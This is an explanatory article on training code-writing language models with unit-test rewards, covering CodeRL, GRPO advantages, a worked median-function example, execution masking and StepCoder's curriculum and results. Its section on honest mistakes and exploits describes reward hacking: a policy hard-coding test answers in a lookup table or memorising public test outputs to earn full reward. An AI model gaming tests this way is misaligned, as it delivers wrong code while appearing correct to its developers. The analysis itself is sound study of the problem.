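# Incomplete Unit Tests as a Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation

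## How test results become a reward

Reinforcement learning from unit tests trains language models to write programs. A unit test gives a program an input, or calls one of its functions, and compares the result with the correct one. During training, the model writes programs for many tasks, a computer runs each program against the tests for its task, and the training software adjusts the model to make programs like those that passed more likely. Nobody has to read or grade the code, which keeps the method cheap. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as a standard step in improving a model after its initial training.

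A task's tests, called its *test suite*, run a program on a few of its possible inputs and may execute only part of its code. An incorrect program can therefore pass every test and be rewarded. The effect on training depends on how developers turn test results into a numerical reward and how the training software uses it.

### From a program to a number

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one. *CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes this in terms of reinforcement learning, where the model is a *policy*, each token is an action, and the reward comes only when the program is complete. Researchers call each complete program drawn this way a *rollout*.

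Conventional training teaches a model to imitate a known correct program, the *reference solution*, by raising the probability of each next token in it. Le and colleagues argued that similarity to a reference solution is a poor measure of whether a program works, whereas tests check its behaviour directly. They trained their models on APPS, which has 10,000 programming problems with about 21 tests each, and also evaluated them on MBPP, which has 974 short problems with three tests each.

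The scoring code can be very short. A listing in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the candidate program and its tests into a temporary directory and runs the tests in a separate process with a three-second limit. It returns 1.0 if they all pass and 0.0 if any fails or the time runs out. A production system needs a secure sandbox around this because the programs are untrusted, but it still outputs one number for the whole program.

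CodeRL distinguished four outcomes.

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| The program passes all tests | +1.0 |
| It runs but fails at least one test | −0.3 |
| It stops with a runtime error | −0.6 |
| It does not compile | −1.0 |

The graded penalties give the policy a signal to learn from while correct programs are still rare, because a program that runs but gives a wrong answer is penalized less than one that crashes. *RLTF* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same values and adds a reward of −0.3 + 1.3 × (tests passed / all tests), which grows with the share of tests passed.

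Most developers now use a simpler reward of 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues call this the conventional choice. Together AI used it for DeepCoder, an open coding model with 14 billion parameters. When a problem had many tests, the company kept only the 15 most challenging, according to The Decoder's *DeepCoder-14B matches OpenAI's o3-mini performance with a smaller footprint*. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) likewise ran answers to competition problems against predefined test cases, and added a separate reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format.

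With a pass/fail reward, every rollout on a hard problem may score 0. Li and colleagues tested whether rewarding the *pass rate*, the fraction of tests passed, works better, and found no reliable gain on three models of four to seven billion parameters. In their main experiment, the pass-rate reward sped up early learning, but by the end the model trained with it solved 40.9% of unseen problems in a single attempt, compared with 40.6% for the model trained on pass/fail. Given 16 attempts per problem, the pass/fail model solved more, 57.6% compared with 55.6%.

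They attribute the result to programs that pass many tests for a bad reason. In one case, a brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time, and so scored higher than a program with the right approach and a small error. The models are small by current standards and the problems come from competitions, so the result may not hold for larger models or other kinds of problems. Still, it explains why developers have kept a reward that looks crude.

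### Five programs and three tests

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a non-empty list of numbers. The median is the middle value of the sorted list, or the mean of the two middle values if the length is even. The test suite has three tests, all of which use lists of odd length. Program A solves the task.

```python
def median(xs):                       # program A
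    s = sorted(xs)
    n = len(s)
    if n % 2 == 0:
        return (s[n//2 - 1] + s[n//2]) / 2
    return s[n//2]

assert median([3, 1, 2]) == 2         # the test suite
assert median([9, 4, 7, 1, 5]) == 5
assert median([8]) == 8
```

The policy samples four more programs for the same task. Program B differs from A only in the line for even lengths, where it averages `s[n//2]` and `s[n//2 + 1]`, so both indices are one too high. Program C sorts the list and returns `s[n//2]` whatever the length. Program D looks up the answer in a table of the three test lists and their answers. Program E is the same as A but doesn't sort the list.

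| Program | Tests passed | Lines of the function body that run | Result for [6, 2, 7] (correct: 6) | Result for [10, 1, 3, 2] (correct: 2.5) | Pass/fail reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 3 | 4 of 5 | 6 | 2.5 | 1 |
| B | 3 of 3 | 4 of 5 | 6 | 6.5 | 1 |
| C | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | error | error | 1 |
| E | 1 of 3 | 4 of 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

### From the number to an update

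The training software uses these rewards to update the policy's parameters. The basic rule, the policy gradient, multiplies the logarithm of each token's probability by an *advantage*, which measures how much better the rollout scored than expected. A positive advantage makes the rollout's tokens more likely, a negative one makes them less likely, and a larger advantage in either direction produces a larger update.

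Methods differ in what they use as the expected score. Le and colleagues had the model write one extra program by always choosing its most probable token, then subtracted that program's reward from each rollout's reward. If the extra program crashes (−0.6), a rollout that fails a test (−0.3) scores 0.3 better than expected, so training makes it more likely even though it is wrong. Le and colleagues wanted this effect because it lets the model learn from imperfect programs. Performance was worse without the subtraction than with any other variant of the reward they compared.

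*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. It clips that ratio, for instance to between 0.8 and 1.2, so that moving the policy further in an update does not increase the objective. For language models, PPO usually takes the expected score from a value model, a second network about the same size as the policy that learns to predict the reward.

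Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does away with the value model. The policy writes several programs for the same task (16 in the case of *DeepSeek-R1*), and the software scores each one against the rest of its group:

advantage of program *i* = (reward of program *i* − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Every token of the program then receives this advantage. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers tend to sample many more programs per task than they would with PPO, because the method compares each program only with others for the same task.

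The five median programs, taken as one group, score 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.8. The squared deviations are 0.04 for each of the four passing programs and 0.64 for E, which average to 0.16, so the standard deviation is 0.4. Programs A, B, C and D each get (1 − 0.8) / 0.4 = +0.5, and E gets (0 − 0.8) / 0.4 = −2. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation, dividing by four instead of five, arrives at about +0.45 and −1.79.)

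Using CodeRL's reward values or the pass rate would not change the advantages in this example. GRPO normalizes the rewards within each group, so when a group has only two distinct scores, it makes no difference whether E receives 0, −0.3 for failing a test, or 1/3 for the one test it passes. The advantages depend only on the share *p* of the group that passes. Each passing program gets √((1 − *p*)/*p*), and each failing one gets −√(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

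When every program in a group passes or every one fails, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing from the task. If the policy had not also written E, the faults in B, C and D would have gained no probability from this group. If only one program in a group of 16 passes, its advantage is about +3.9, so on hard tasks a single wrong program that passes the tests can strongly shift the policy toward writing similar programs.

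### What the tests leave unchecked

*Coverage* is the share of a program's lines, or of its branches (the alternative paths at each `if`), that run during its tests. Partial coverage is easy to find in training data. For example, *StepCoder* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows an APPS problem for which one test input runs only 75% of the reference solution.

The line for even lengths is right in A and wrong in B, but no test runs it, so the difference can't affect any test result. This kind of gap is called *unexecuted code*, and it is the only kind a coverage tool can find.

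Tests can also run code on too few inputs. The lookup line in D succeeds in all three tests but fails on every other list. Programs that don't look up their answers can have the same problem. If C mistakenly sorted its numbers as text, it would still order single digits correctly and pass all three tests, but it would put 10 before 9.

C has a different kind of gap. The task requires the program to average two middle values, but C has no code to do this, so a tool that marks unexecuted lines would not reveal the omission.

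Coverage is therefore weak evidence that a program is correct. Among the median programs, C and D are wrong but have full line coverage, while A, the only correct program, has four of its five lines covered. One test with a list of even length, such as [10, 1, 3, 2], would expose B, C and D, but somebody has to think of that test, and a coverage report on C or D would not show that it is missing.

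The usual reward ignores coverage. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 50 papers and treat coverage as a separate signal from whether the program compiles and passes its tests. They find coverage useful for generating tests and locating bugs, but recommend test results as the main reward for writing code and for repairing it in large repositories.

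### Honest mistakes and exploits

A *false positive* is a wrong program that the test suite accepts. B, C and D are false positives. A *false negative* is a correct program that the suite rejects. None of the five programs is a false negative, but if the tests compared printed text, a correct program that printed 2.0 where the test expected 2 would lose its reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers, reports that test suites err mostly by accepting wrong programs, whereas rule-based checkers of mathematical answers err mostly by rejecting right answers. It also notes that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false positives.

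*Specification gaming* means meeting a stated objective without achieving the outcome its designer wanted. When the objective is a training reward, researchers usually call this reward hacking. Program D is a clear example. It is an *exploit*, a program that gets the reward by using a weakness in the tests instead of solving the task.

Like D, B and C pass the tests without being working median functions, but they pass for a different reason. They compute the median correctly for every list of odd length, so they would pass any further tests that use such lists. Their faults did not help them pass, which makes them honest mistakes, or *natural false positives*. D passes only because its table contains the answers to these three tests, and changing a single number in one of the test lists would make it fail. A person reading the code would see this difference at once, but the reward function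 uses only the test results, which are the same for all three programs, so it gives each a reward of 1.

A policy can write D only if it can produce the answers to the tests. This is easy with MBPP because the prompt contains all three answers, and Le and colleagues warned that this might very occasionally lead a model to hard-code them in an if-expression. DeepCoder's developers worried that the model had memorized answers to public tests. According to VentureBeat's *DeepCoder delivers top coding performance in efficient 14B open model*, carefully selecting problems and rewarding only programs that pass every test prevents such tricks. The reward rule alone can prevent them only if the suite includes tests whose answers the policy does not have. Otherwise, the policy can write D, which passes every test in the suite and receives the full reward.

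The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) similarly describes rule-based checks, including test cases, as "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". For R1, DeepSeek avoided using neural networks to judge reasoning tasks, having observed that such judges are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training. Tests are plausibly more resistant than learned judges, since persuasive wording has no effect on a unit test. But D passes without manipulating the check, because it returns exactly the three values the tests require.

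## Theory: what a test result says about each line of code

In the median example, program A has the right line for lists of even length and program B has a wrong one. No test runs either line, yet GRPO gives every token of both programs the same advantage, +0.5. According to policy-gradient theory, this has no effect on the untested line's probability when averaged over many samples, but in any one training run it shifts that probability in a direction that depends on chance.

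### Why an irrelevant token averages to zero

Dou and colleagues write the training objective as a sum over tokens, which gives an update of this form:

update = sum over tokens *t* of *A*ₜ × ∇ log π(*y*ₜ | task, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

Here π(…) is the probability that the policy gives to token *y*ₜ after the preceding text, and *A*ₜ is the advantage. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises the log of this probability fastest.

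OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter of the AI company's teaching material on reinforcement learning, proves a short lemma about the gradient term. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, and they still do after any change to the parameters, so their gradients add up to zero:

Σ ∇π(*v*) = 0, summed over every possible token *v*

The rule for differentiating a logarithm gives ∇π(*v*) = π(*v*) × ∇ log π(*v*), and therefore

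Σ π(*v*) × ∇ log π(*v*) = 0

The left-hand side is the average of ∇ log π over the tokens that the policy would sample at that point. If the choice of token does not affect the reward, either directly or through later tokens, the advantage has the same expected value whichever token the policy samples. That value is then a constant factor in the average of the advantage times ∇ log π, so the average is zero.

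OpenAI applies the lemma to rewards that an agent collected before it took an action. The action can't affect those rewards, so their terms have zero mean but nonzero variance and only add noise to the estimate. Extending this to unexecuted code is an inference, but it needs no further mathematics. Such code adds *noise*, which shrinks as the number of samples grows, but not *bias*, an error that more samples don't remove.

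The same lemma justifies replacing the raw reward with an advantage. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that subtracting a baseline, such as the expected score, leaves the expected gradient unchanged. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a well-chosen baseline can greatly reduce the gradient estimate's variance.

A token's advantage is the expected reward with that token minus the expected reward from the policy's average choice at the same point. If a token can't affect the reward, its advantage is zero. Comparing a perfect value model's predictions before and after the token would also give zero, with no noise. Real value models are imperfect, and GRPO has none, so it gives the token the advantage of the whole program. By this definition, Dou and colleagues are right that unexecuted code leads to inaccurate advantages.

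### The untested line in numbers

Suppose the model writes the right even-length line with probability 0.7 and the wrong one with probability 0.3. (These figures and the calculations from them are illustrations, not published results.) Both versions begin with `return (s[n//2`, so which one the model writes depends almost entirely on the next token, which is the start of either ` - 1` or `]`.

The model computes a score for each option and converts the scores into probabilities. If the right line has probability 0.7, the gradient of the written line's log-probability with respect to the right line's score is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 when the model writes the right line and −0.7 when it writes the wrong one. If both programs pass with advantage *a*, the right line's score changes by +0.3*a* or −0.7*a*, multiplied by the learning rate. The average change is zero, because 0.7 × 0.3*a* − 0.3 × 0.7*a* =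 0.

The wrong line is rarer but moves the score further each time it appears, so the two effects cancel on average. In a single batch they usually don't. If *k* out of ten passing programs contain the right line, their combined effect is (*k* − 7)*a*, which is zero only when *k* is 7. That happens in about 27% of such batches. In the rest, the score moves, and nothing in the rewards makes it move toward the right line rather than the wrong one.

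The five programs from the median example show how this can go wrong. We assume the same probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 for each program that has an even-length line.

| Program | Advantage | Even-length line | Change in the right line's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5 | right | +0.15 |
| B | +0.5 | wrong | −0.35 |
| C | +0.5 | none | 0 |
| D | +0.5 | none | 0 |
| E | −2 | right | −0.60 |
| Total | | | −0.80 |

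Training on this group makes the correct even-length line less likely, mostly because of E. E contains that line but fails because it doesn't sort the list, and the penalty applies to all of its tokens.

*Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (2018) has a toy example with the same structure. A walker earns a reward for stepping forward plus a random amount that it cannot influence. Removing the random amount from the advantage reduces the variance of the gradient by an amount proportional to the variance it adds to the reward. Similarly, the reward for the even-length line depends partly on whether the program sorts its list, which that line does not control.

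Dividing by the standard deviation keeps this noise strong, because the squared advantages in a mixed group always average 1, whether half the programs pass or almost all do. *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation* (Kumar, Kumar and Gupta, 2026) uses a version of GRPO without the division. The advantages in the example would then be +0.2 and −0.8, their squares would average 0.16, and the noise would fade as the group came closer to all passing or all failing.

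The noise stops once all programs in a group receive the same reward. *ExTra* (2026) notes that only a KL penalty then remains, if the developers use one. This penalty pulls the policy back toward a reference copy of the model. It should also limit how far an untested line's probability drifts, but it pulls that probability toward its original value whether or not the line was correct.

### How far training can drift

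Experiments with random rewards show what updates can do when the reward contains no information about correctness. They are an extreme case because nothing in the response affects the reward, whereas the reward for a program with one untested line still depends on the rest of its code.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026, *Probe with Participation Trophies*) trained intermediate versions of OLMo-2, an open language model with seven billion parameters, on arithmetic problems with random rewards. One version solved 13.5% of unseen problems before this training and gained an average of 26.8 percentage points across eight runs, mostly because four of them ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Across twelve versions from the same stage of the model's development, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. Random rewards also produced gains for some later versions on Python problems from MBPP.

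So updates that average to zero at each step can still change a model a lot, and their effect on accuracy doesn't have to average to zero. Mao and colleagues propose that some random updates strengthen useful behaviour the model could already produce. When they trained two versions of OLMo-2 on identical responses with identical random rewards, the more developed version gained more on average. Random updates might therefore improve an untested line if the model already tends to write it well, but the tests wouldn't have caused the improvement.

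Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) also found in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that results depend on the model and the problems. When they trained a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model on hard competition problems with random rewards, its accuracy fluctuated like a random walk and improved little. Another model, trained without PPO's clipping, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on a mathematics benchmark within 100 steps, then dropped sharply when its gradients exploded around step 150.

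Their theory covers a choice between two options, like the one in the median example. A single unclipped update with random rewards makes the choice more one-sided on average, as measured by entropy, if the more likely option has a probability below about 0.824, and more even if the probability is above that. At 0.7, the choice about the even-length line should therefore tend to become more one-sided, though the policy may end up favoring either version. Clipping strengthens this tendency. In experiments with one model, entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it.

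The zero average also applies only to the unexecuted tokens' own contribution to the update. The same parameters produce all of a model's code, so updates from executed lines, in this task or another, can change how the model writes the lines for even lengths. If another task's tests run a similar line, training on that task will probably help with the median as well.

### Can unexecuted code affect the reward?

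Dou and colleagues base their execution mask on the claim that code the tests don't run doesn't affect the reward. This is a good approximation for many lines, but it isn't always true.

Python parses a whole file before running any of it, so a missing bracket in the even-length line would make all three tests fail. The program would then score −1 instead of +1 under the reward values that Dou and colleagues took from CodeRL. An unexecuted line can also break a program without a syntax error. If it contains the keyword `yield`, Python turns the entire function into a generator, and `median([3, 1, 2])` no longer returns 2. The tests therefore check that an unexecuted line is valid Python, and the model can learn this from training, though it can't learn which indices are right.

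A more common problem is that untested code can affect the tested code after it, because the model writes each token based on all the earlier ones. In program A, the untested even-length line comes just before `return s[n//2]`, which every test runs. Suppose the model gets that last line right 95% of the time after a right even-length line, but only 75% of the time after a wrong one, because it repeats its indexing mistake. Programs with the right even-length line then pass more often, so the average update to that line's score is no longer zero. With a reward of 1 or 0 and no division by the standard deviation, the average update is 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.95 − 0.75) = +0.042 per program. Training would then favor the right line even though no test runs it. The effect is even clearer for comments, which never run but can strongly influence the code that follows.

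Whether a block runs also depends on other code. The condition `if n % 2 == 0` runs in every test of program A, and its result keeps the next line from running. This other code can come later in the program. Suppose the model writes a helper function, then calls it if the helper is right and usually works around it if the helper is wrong. Nobody can tell which of the helper's tokens are unexecuted until the complete program has run.

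This matters because the zero-mean lemma applies to the policy's choices given only what came before them. OpenAI's *Extra Material* gives the example of a person who decides each morning, with even odds, whether to jog or go to work early. Given only what happened before the decision, the chance of a jog is 50%, but given that the person went to work early, it is zero. Leaving out helpers because the finished program did not call them also uses information from after the choice. The helpers left out would be wrong more often than usual, so their contributions would not average to zero. In this example the selection is useful, because it stops training from rewarding wrong helpers in programs that passed without them. It is still a bias, and it could do harm in other programs.

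### What an execution mask can and cannot do

An execution mask leaves the tokens of unexecuted code out of the update. In the five-program group, it would set the entries for A, B and E to zero, so the correct even-length line would no longer lose 0.8 because of an unrelated mistake. If the masked tokens have no effect on the reward, the expected update stays the same and estimating it takes fewer samples.

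*Factored Policy Gradients* (Spooner, Vadori and Ganesh, 2021) analyses a general form of this idea for tasks in which each part of an action influences only some of the goals. Dropping the goals that a part doesn't influence removes variance without introducing bias, if the map of influences is correct. The result also requires the policy to choose the groups of action parts independently of one another. A language model chooses each token based on the earlier ones, so a coverage report is only an approximate map of what influenced the reward.

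Masking would probably reduce the noise moderately. If each token contributed equally to the noise, masking a quarter of them would remove about a quarter of it, roughly the same benefit as sampling a third more programs. In practice, the contributions differ widely, because tokens that the model is almost certain to write add very little noise. A program that doesn't parse needs separate treatment, because none of its code runs and masking all of it would remove the whole penalty. Kumar and colleagues apply the penalty where the interpreter reports the error.

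Masking the wrong line in B stops B's reward from raising the line's probability, but doesn't lower that probability. The policy would keep generating the line about 30% of the time unless something else in training changed that.

A mask also can't separate good lines from bad among those that ran. In E, the missing sort caused the failure, but the mask would still penalize the correct executed lines around it. Kumar and colleagues extend this objection to every program that runs to completion, arguing that all of its tokens have been executed and masking can't distinguish between them. That is too strong, because program A runs to completion without executing its even-length line.

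The mask would change nothing for C and D, which have full line coverage. The code missing from C has no tokens to mask, and each token of D's lookup table would keep its advantage of +0.5. In A, however, the mask would remove the reward from the line that C and D are missing.

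## StepCoder: training on partial programs and masking unexecuted code

The execution mask comes from StepCoder, a training method that Dou and colleagues, mostly at Fudan University, released in February 2024 and presented at the ACL conference that August. StepCoder combines the mask with a *curriculum*, in which the model starts by finishing mostly written programs and later writes whole programs itself. The curriculum is meant to help with tasks so long that the model almost never earns a reward, while the mask is meant to keep rewards from being applied to code the tests didn't run. In the published results, the curriculum helped more than the mask.

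### One program, two problems

Dou and colleagues motivate both parts of StepCoder with the APPS problem for which one test input runs only 75% of the reference solution. The program builds a table of numbers row by row and checks whether the first entries of the rows all have the same sign. Several `if` statements handle special cases, such as a row of zeros. All the numbers in the test input are positive, so the program should never reach the lines for a table whose first two rows start with opposite signs, for example.

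The 75% figure describes one input and one human-written solution. A problem's full set of tests would normally run more of a solution than any single test. The example shows that some code can go unexecuted, but the mask acts on programs that the model writes, and Dou and colleagues don't report how much of those programs typically goes unexecuted.

The same program illustrates why rewards can be rare. Each conditional statement adds another path through the code, and the model has to get all of them right. Dou and colleagues write the probability of a correct program as

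*P* ∝ *P*ₒ × *P*(CS₁) × *P*(CS₂) × *P*(CS₃)

where *P*(CSᵢ) is the probability that the model completes the *i*-th conditional statement and *P*ₒ is the probability for the rest of the code. Harder tasks tend to need more conditional statements, so the product can shrink exponentially. A common remedy in reinforcement learning is to hand out extra rewards along the way. Dou and colleagues argue that this doesn't work with unit tests, because the tests can only run a finished program.

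### Starting near the end

Their solution adapts an idea from robotics and video games. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots on tasks such as sliding a ring onto a peg, which a robot almost never completes by moving at random. They placed the robot at the goal, had it make a few random movements away, and trained it to return. Then they moved the starting positions gradually farther from the goal. At each stage they chose positions from which the robot succeeded sometimes but not always, because those give the strongest learning signal.

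OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* applied a similar curriculum to a video game. The agent started near the end of a recorded demonstration, and the starting point gradually moved back toward the beginning. OpenAI found that the agent benefited from the demonstration only when the starting point moved gradually.

Programs suit this approach well because a reference solution already contains, in order, every token that leads to the goal. Cutting a shorter or longer piece off its end gives a starting point nearer to or farther from a correct program. For robots, Florensa and colleagues needed a simulator that could put the robot in any position, and tasks in which the robot could undo its movements.

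For each training problem, StepCoder works as follows:

1. Parse the reference solution into a syntax tree and list the positions where its conditional statements begin.
2. Give the model the task description and the reference solution up to the start of a late conditional statement.
3. Let the model write the rest, join the two parts, and run the tests on the combined program. The reward values are the same as in CodeRL.
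4. Update the model with PPO, using only tokens that the model wrote. The borrowed part of the reference solution adds nothing to the gradient, so the model doesn't learn to imitate it.
5. Once the model's success rate on the problem passes a threshold, move the starting point back to an earlier conditional statement.
6. In the last stage, give the model only the task description, as in ordinary training.

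A solution with *E* conditional statements gets

number of stages = ⌈√*E*⌉

stride = ⌈*E* / ⌈√*E*⌉⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and the stride is the number of conditional statements by which the starting point moves back each time. With nine conditional statements, there are three stages and the stride is three. The model first writes the code from the seventh conditional statement on, then from the fourth, then the whole program. With ten, there are four stages, and the model writes the last one, then the last four, the last seven and all ten. Dou and colleagues chose the square root to save time, since moving back one conditional statement at a time would take nine stages instead of three. The reference solution to the median task has a single `if`, which gives a single stage, so the curriculum would change nothing there.

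The success rate is a moving average that starts at zero in every stage. After each program, the old average is multiplied by 1 − α, and α is added if the program passed all its tests. Dou and colleagues don't give the values of α or the threshold. If α were 0.1 and the threshold 0.5, a model at the start of a stage would need seven successes in a row to reach the next one.

StepCoder's pseudocode appears to contain a misprint. When a problem passes its threshold, the pseudocode replaces the stage counter *c* with min(*c* − 1, 0), which would move the model straight from the easiest stage to the whole program and then make the counter negative. The accompanying description only makes sense with max(*c* − 1, 0).

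### Why a late start helps

Suppose a solution has nine conditional statements, and the model has a 0.5 chance of getting each one right and always gets the rest of the code right. If it writes the whole program, it succeeds on average once in 512 attempts, so the 16 rollouts that Dou and colleagues sampled per problem would include a correct program only about 3% of the time. If it has to write only the last three conditional statements, it succeeds on average once in eight attempts, and 16 rollouts would include a correct program about 88% of the time.

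The later stages also become easier because the model has already practised the end of the program. The last column below applies if training has raised the chance for each practised conditional statement to 0.9.

| Stage | Conditional statements the model writes | Chance of a success in 16 rollouts, without practice | Chance of a success in 16 rollouts, with practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | last 3 | 88% | 88% |
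| 2 | last 6 | 22% | 78% |
| 3 | all 9 | 3% | 67% |

Ideally, the model masters each stage completely before moving on. It then needs eight attempts on average for its first success in each stage, or 24 in total, compared with 512 when it starts from the beginning. OpenAI described the same advantage for games, where the time needed to learn a sequence of actions grows linearly with its length instead of exponentially.

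Real training will gain less than this. CodeRL's graded penalties provide some signal even when no program passes, and a model may have much better odds than 0.5 on routine conditional statements. The model also practises by finishing the reference solution. When it later has to start from the task description alone, it may choose a different algorithm, and that practice will help less.

The tests also determine when the model moves to the next stage of the curriculum. If they barely exercise the end of a program, the model can pass an early stage with a faulty ending, and the starting point will still move back.

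### Which tokens the mask removes

After each rollout, StepCoder records which generated tokens ran during the tests and leaves the rest out of the policy's loss. Together with the rule about borrowed code, this means the model learns only from tokens that it wrote and that the tests executed.

As a side effect, the mask narrows down where the fault could be when a program fails. Suppose a ten-line program crashes on its third line. Without the mask, the −0.6 penalty makes all ten lines less likely, including the seven that never ran. With the mask, the penalty applies only to the code up to the crash. The mask also excludes unexecuted code from the penalty when a function returns too early or a wrong condition skips a correct block.

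Dou and colleagues don't say whether they applied the mask to programs that fail to compile, which have no executed code. The choice probably made little difference to their results, since the original model, the one trained with ordinary PPO and StepCoder each produced programs that failed to compile less than 1% of the time. StepCoder had the lowest rate, most clearly on the harder problems.

They also leave open how finely the mask divides up a program. Coverage tools usually work line by line, and if the mask does too, its effect depends on the code's layout. In the median example, a line-based mask removes the even-length calculation from program A because it is on its own line. If both cases were written on one line, as in `return x if n % 2 == 0 else y`, the mask would keep the whole line once the tests ran it, including the expression that Python skipped. It is also unclear whether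 the mask removes comments, which never run but which the model learns to write along with the code.

### The APPS+ dataset

To train StepCoder, Dou and colleagues built APPS+, a cleaned version of APPS. They dropped problems that lacked inputs, outputs or a reference solution. Some other problems had reference solutions that didn't compile or gave results that didn't match the expected output. Dou and colleagues standardized the format of inputs and outputs and ran the tests on every remaining problem. When the results didn't match, they read the problem description and either corrected the expected output or removed the problem.

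APPS+ has 7,456 problems, of which 2,850 are introductory, 4,020 are at job-interview level and 586 come from competitions. (The text of the ACL version gives 7,413, but its counts for the three levels add up to 7,456.) The average reference solution is 21.9 lines long. About half of the problems are for training, a quarter for validation and a quarter for testing.

Cleaning left APPS+ with only about three tests per problem, compared with about 21 in APPS, which is awkward for a method designed around incomplete tests. Dou and colleagues list this as a limitation, attribute it to a lack of time and staff, and say they hope to reach an average of more than ten.

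The sample problem in the StepCoder paper shows how little the tests can check. The task is to count the ways in which one string occurs as a subsequence of another. The only test uses the strings "rabbbit" and "rabbit" with the answer 3, which also appear as a worked example in the task description. This test runs every line of the reference solution, but a function that always returns 3 would also receive the full reward.

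### What each part contributed

Dou and colleagues used different methods to train separate copies of DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of APPS+ test problems that each copy solved in a single attempt.

| Training method | Introductory | Interview | Competition | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 49.4 | 18.7 | 3.6 | 29.2 |
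| Imitating reference solutions | 50.1 | 19.0 | 6.4 | 29.8 |
| PPO | 53.7 | 20.1 | 5.0 | 31.7 |
| RLTF | 55.1 | 20.8 | 6.4 | 32.7 |
| PPO with mask only | 58.7 | 21.7 | 7.1 | 34.6 |
| PPO with curriculum only | 58.4 | 23.3 | 8.6 | 35.5 |
| StepCoder (both) | 59.7 | 23.5 | 8.6 | 36.1 |

The full method beat ordinary PPO by 4.4 percentage points and RLTF, which adds penalties for the code around an error, by 3.4. The curriculum alone gained 3.8 points over PPO, and the mask alone gained 2.9.

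Adding the mask to the curriculum, however, raised the score by only 0.6 points. To judge whether that is more than chance, we need the number of test problems. Dou and colleagues put 700 introductory, 1,000 interview and 140 competition problems in the validation set, and describe the test set as another quarter of the data. If we weight the scores for the three levels by these numbers, we get the overall scores to within 0.1 points, so the test set almost certainly has about 1,840 problems too. A gain of 0.6 points is then about 11 problems.

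With 1,840 problems, a score of 36% has a standard error of about 1.1 points. Comparing two models on the same problems is somewhat more precise, because the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same for both. But even if the models' results differed on only one problem in ten, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.7 points. The extra gain from the mask is therefore too small to distinguish from zero.

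The mask's 2.9-point gain over PPO is better evidence that the mask has an effect. The gain corresponds to 54 problems and is probably too large to be due to chance in which problems were in the test set. But reinforcement learning is also noisy, and two runs of the same method can produce models of different quality. Dou and colleagues report one score per method and no repeated runs, so we can't tell how much of the gain would remain if the training were repeated.

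If both gains are real, they overlap, since the combined gain was 4.4 points rather than their sum of 6.7. One possible reason is that mistakes early in a program often leave later code unexecuted. Early in the curriculum, the reference solution supplies the beginning of the program, so the model can't make those mistakes and the mask has less to remove. Dou and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

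StepCoder reports that the curriculum is especially helpful on competition problems, as one would expect if long programs are the main obstacle. The results are consistent with this, but the numbers are tiny. Out of 140 competition problems, PPO solved 7, the mask alone 10, the curriculum alone 12 and the full method 12.

Extra training could account for part of the curriculum's advantage. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that StepCoder takes longer to train than PPO, but they don't say how much longer, or whether PPO would have matched its results given the same computing time.

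### Results on other benchmarks

Dou and colleagues also tested the trained models on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems, and on MBPP, without training on either. On HumanEval, StepCoder scored 78.7%, while both the starting model and ordinary PPO scored 78.0%, a difference of one problem.

StepCoder raised the MBPP score from the starting model's 64.2% to 67.0%, while PPO reached 65.0%. This is encouraging but far from conclusive, because the standard error of these scores is about 1.5 points if Dou and colleagues used all 974 problems, and about 2.1 if they used the standard test set of 500. They didn't report HumanEval or MBPP scores for the mask or the curriculum alone, so we can't tell from these benchmarks which part was responsible.

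The difference between StepCoder and imitation is much clearer. Training the same model to copy the reference solutions in APPS+ lowered its HumanEval score from 78.0% to 55.5% and its MBPP score from 64.2% to 54.8%. A few of the new errors were wrong function names, but most were incorrect programs. StepCoder used the same solutions as starting points without lowering either score, which supports excluding that code from the gradient.

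A later comparison by Kumar and colleagues probably doesn't provide independent evidence about the mask. Their own method compares a failing program with a reference solution to find where it goes wrong, and their results include a baseline called "StepCoder-mask", which they describe as masking unexecuted code. They conclude from its scores that masking isn't enough for programs that are nearly correct. But the scores, 78.7% on HumanEval and 67.0% on MBPP, are exactly the ones that Dou and colleagues published for the full method, with the curriculum. Kumar and colleagues' figures for the starting model, PPO and RLTF all differ from the earlier ones on at least one of the two benchmarks, so they most likely copied the StepCoder scores, which would then reflect the curriculum as well as the mask.

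### A wrong program among the successes

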